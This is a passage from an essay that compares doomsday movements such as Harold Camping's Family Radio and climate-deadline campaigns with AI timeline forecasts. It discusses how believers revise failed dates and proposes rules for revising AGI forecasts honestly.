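Those figures give a lower limit on how strongly the Family Radio members believed. If p is the chance that the world carries on as normal and δ is the value today of a dollar in four weeks' time, a person is indifferent between $5 now and v dollars later when

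5 = δ × p × v

The median Adventist's choice implies that δ is 5/7. If v is $500, p is 1.4%. Someone who refuses $500 therefore believes the prophecy has at least a 98.6% chance of being true, assuming she is otherwise as patient as the Adventists.

However, a member who privately doubted Camping would have lost fairly little by refusing to wait. The average loss was about $5 in one version of the experiment, where the choice had only a 6% chance of counting, and about $37 in the other, where the chance was 50%. Members refused equally often in both versions, and they chose in private, which suggests that they weren't just showing loyalty. But the sample was small, about half of those approached declined to take part after reading the consent form, and nobody knows whether members would have refused a much larger sum, such as $50,000.

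On average, the Adventists gave about a 40% chance that Judgement Day would come in their lifetime. Spread evenly over 40 years, that is less than 0.1% for any four weeks, so they had almost no reason to prefer money now to money four weeks later. The two groups had similar theology, so the difference in what they did with their money came from the precise date. Someone who thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe this century likewise has little reason to change her plans for next month, unlike someone who is sure the catastrophe will come next month.

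Researchers could offer AI forecasters a similar choice between $100 now and a larger sum in 2030. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance that money will be useless by then should ask for at least $125, plus whatever she would normally want for waiting. If she asks for much less, she may believe her forecast less than she says. This test would be less precise than the 2011 one, because advanced AI might leave people alive and so rich that $100 would mean little to them.

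### After 21 May

Augenblick and colleagues also collected 1,538 messages from an online forum about the prophecy, from the month before the date and the month after. Two hours after the predicted start, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the event would come at midnight in Jerusalem. Members endorsed this in eight other posts over the next few hours. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the moderator had ignored daylight saving time, which allowed another hour. Members kept proposing new times until 23 May, when Camping announced that the judgement had taken place spiritually.

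Many Family Radio members conceded that the date might have been wrong but kept their belief in the judgement. Augenblick and colleagues compared this with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's respected account of science, in which scientists protect their central claims with secondary ones that they can change when a prediction fails.

The forum's revisions were convenient, but each gave a specific time and was proved wrong within hours. Camping's revision could not be proved wrong, because nobody can observe a spiritual judgement. Martin and Charles Laughead made the same kind of change when they decided that the rescue hadn't been physical.

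### Deadlines in climate politics

Climate campaigners also set dates, though these are usually deadlines for action rather than predictions of when disaster will strike. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy warned in a *Nature* essay, "Three years to safeguard our climate", that the temperature goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) responded to the passing of that date with the question "Now what?" Supporters of a missed deadline can say it is too late, set a new date or admit that the old one never marked a sudden threshold, but each response has drawbacks for them.

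In 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that, at the current rate, warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years later. Headlines said there were 12 years left to avoid catastrophe, which used only the early end of the range and treated a temperature threshold as the start of a disaster. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) called this a misuse of science and urged the IPCC to challenge it openly.

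Asayama and colleagues feared that politicians would extend a tight deadline instead of meeting it. Politicians could redefine success to let temperatures pass 1.5°C as long as they came back down later, or block some sunlight to hold temperatures steady, which would delay the deadline without cutting emissions. Asayama and colleagues also feared that the public might stop trusting climate scientists if the date passed and nothing dramatic happened. They thought governments could use an emergency to justify authoritarian measures, and that policies judged only on whether they met the date might be unjust or unsustainable.

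Some of this relies on 2012 research by Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir on how scarcity affects attention, and the studies that followed it have replicated poorly. But the worry about extensions doesn't depend on that research, because politicians have an obvious motive to avoid appearing to have failed.

The case for deadlines is that people understand time better than tonnes of carbon dioxide. Asayama and colleagues accepted this and acknowledged that the 12-year deadline may have increased the sense of urgency, as the growth of a youth climate movement suggested. They also linked the deadline to the proposed Green New Deal in the United States and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. Dierickx (2019) objected in a blog reply, *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, that climate negotiations and social movements are already built around a temperature target. His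 objection is reasonable, because anyone who knows the target and the rate of warming can work out a date, whether or not campaigners announce it.

Asayama and colleagues wrote a commentary and had no data on how people respond to deadlines. The 12-year headline may have contributed to the wave of activism, but the IPCC's findings might have caused it without the headline. An experimenter could give people the same findings with a 12-year deadline, with the full range of 12 to 34 years or with no date, then record what they believe and do over the following year. Telling some participants later that the deadline has moved would be the most useful part of the experiment. If Asayama and colleagues are right, those who read the single date should lose more trust than those who read the range.

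A climate deadline is a date for action, so if emissions are still rising after 2020, the danger is at least as great as before. Campaigners who set a date for an AI treaty are setting the same kind of deadline, and missing it wouldn't show that they were wrong about the technology. A forecast is different, because if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, that is evidence against anyone who was confident that it would.

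### Are short timelines millenarian?

Millenarian movements expect a sudden end to the present world, followed by a perfect one for those who are saved. *The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022) compares them with worry about AI because the claims share a form: a god-like creature may soon arrive, and we will have heaven on earth if we do the right things first and perish if we don't. Briggs thought claims of this form were rarely correct. He thought people worried about AI should know how they sound to others, though he wasn't trying to talk them out of worrying. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* likewise sets "AI doomers" beside a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world.

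Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes the comparison with secular predictions. After the First World War, politicians and writers expected the next war to destroy civilisation. The former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich popularised the idea that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s. The essay argues that people want such predictions more often than the disasters happen, but accepts that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning.

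Some of these failed predictions are more informative than others. Baldwin correctly predicted that aircraft would devastate cities but underestimated how much would survive. Palladium also lists industrial pollution as a predicted catastrophe that didn't happen, but credits the filters and waste treatment that most wealthy countries made compulsory in the 1970s. If the warnings helped to bring in those laws, the prediction failed partly because people acted on it.

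One commenter on *The AI messiah* who rejects the label said that people working on AI risk reason more carefully than most millenarians and invite more criticism, but was very worried that this might stop being true. Camping's followers could have said something similar, since he told them that the biblical evidence was "too overwhelming and specific to be wrong". An outside check is better evidence than either group's opinion of itself. In the AI Digest's survey, which is a modest check of this kind, respondents with shorter timelines forecast AI benchmarks about as accurately as the others.

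Another commenter disputed the comparison group by giving counterexamples. A physicist who warned in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming was right, and so was a doctor who warned in January 2020 that a new disease could kill millions. The Aztecs had heard many false prophecies before Europeans arrived in 1519 and destroyed their state. But these examples were chosen because the warnings came true, just as a list of failed apocalypses includes only failed predictions.

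The choice of comparison group affects a reader's starting estimate more than the estimate she should end with. One reader might start with a 1-in-200 chance that a prediction of this kind is right. To reach 20%, she needs evidence about 50 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. A reader who starts at 1 in 20, because she is thinking of new weapons and epidemics, needs evidence only about five times as likely. Both still have to examine the evidence about AI, which the comparison with religion doesn't provide.

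*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* points out that nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would contain only failures even if some of the predictions had been likely to come true. This doesn't excuse failed predictions of lesser catastrophes, such as Martin's flood and Ehrlich's famines, which would have left plenty of survivors to confirm them.

The commenter who raised the Aztecs also suggested that AI might be a real worry which people force into a familiar Christian plot, with one powerful being arriving at a particular moment. A slower change, in which many AI systems gradually take over the economy, would then get too little attention because it makes a worse story. On this view, critics should be suspicious of the single dramatic date rather than the danger itself.

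### Where the likeness holds

The AI safety community, like the doomsday groups, predicts dates, believes the stakes are enormous and has members who know one another well. Some members have also made sacrifices because of their beliefs. A researcher who gave up a degree or her savings because she expected AGI by 2028 may find, as Charles Laughead did, that she has given up too much to doubt her belief.

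But AI forecasters can learn that they are wrong before the date arrives. Camping derived his date, 21 May 2011, from biblical texts and arithmetic, so no earlier event could have counted against it. AI forecasters can check their predictions against benchmark scores, company revenues and METR's measurements. These are better evidence of what AI will be able to do than of whether it will be catastrophic, so the objection is stronger against confident predictions of doom than against early dates for AGI.

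Forecasters also publish probabilities. Family Radio's members put at least 98.6% on a single day, whereas the distribution that Toby Ord took from Daniel Kokotajlo has 28% of its probability in the current presidential term. The drawback is that a term without AGI wouldn't refute a 28% forecast.

The revisions also differ in direction. A prophet whose date has passed can only choose a later one, while the *AI 2027* forecasts have moved both later and earlier before their dates arrived. One would expect revisions in both directions from people who respond to evidence, but also from people who respond to the mood around them.

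These differences apply only to people who use the measurements and probabilities. A follower who remembers only "2027", feels certain of it and can't name a result that would change her mind is in much the same position as a Family Radio member, even if the forecaster she got the date from is not.

### Reasonable and evasive postponements

A forecaster who moves a predicted date back may be learning from a failure or hiding it. Valentine proposed that people reconsider their focus on doom if January 2028 feels much like 2025, but this test relies on a feeling, which is consistent with either explanation. It would be easier to tell which is right if the forecaster had written down her predictions, and how she would revise them, before she knew the results.

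Part of a forecaster's revision after a missed date follows from her original forecast. Suppose that in January 2027 she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 25% later. If 2028 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else, the remaining probabilities double, to 30% for 2029, 20% for 2030 and 50% for later. Her median moves from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030. Anyone could have calculated the new date in advance, though critics might accuse her of pushing the date back by two years. To justify a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, rather than 30%, she would need new evidence that it was close.

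A forecaster shouldn't have to wait for her predicted date to pass before revising her forecast. She could name an earlier result whose likelihood differs between her early and late scenarios, such as AI completing a month-long research project unaided by the end of 2027. She might put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 50%, and think this result is 80% likely if AGI arrives by then and 20% likely otherwise. A success should then raise her estimate to 80%, and a failure should lower it to 20%. Writing down both figures commits her to the revision even if it is unwelcome.

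A forecaster should also say beforehand what would excuse a delay. Many AI forecasts assume that governments and companies won't deliberately slow progress, so a slowdown would be a fair reason. She should specify what would count as one, for example a six-month halt to training at the leading companies, and roughly how long a delay it would cause. When the flood failed to come, Martin claimed that her group's light had prevented it, but she hadn't given this reason beforehand and nobody could check it.

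Repeated failures should also reduce a forecaster's confidence in her method. If she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in each of four successive two-year periods and it arrives in none of them, then by her own figures, that run had a 1-in-16 chance. She could promise to stop using the method once the chance of such a run falls below 10%. Harold Camping instead became more confident after his prediction failed. In 1992 he published a book proposing September 1994 as a possible date. When nothing happened, Family Radio explained that important biblical information hadn't yet been known, and by 2011 Camping said there was no longer any question about his new date.

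A forecaster will sometimes have a good reason for a revision that her rules don't cover. She should then state what the new forecast predicts that the old one did not, and by when, so that others can check it. She could also ask someone who disagrees with her to judge whether she would have accepted equally strong evidence for an earlier date.
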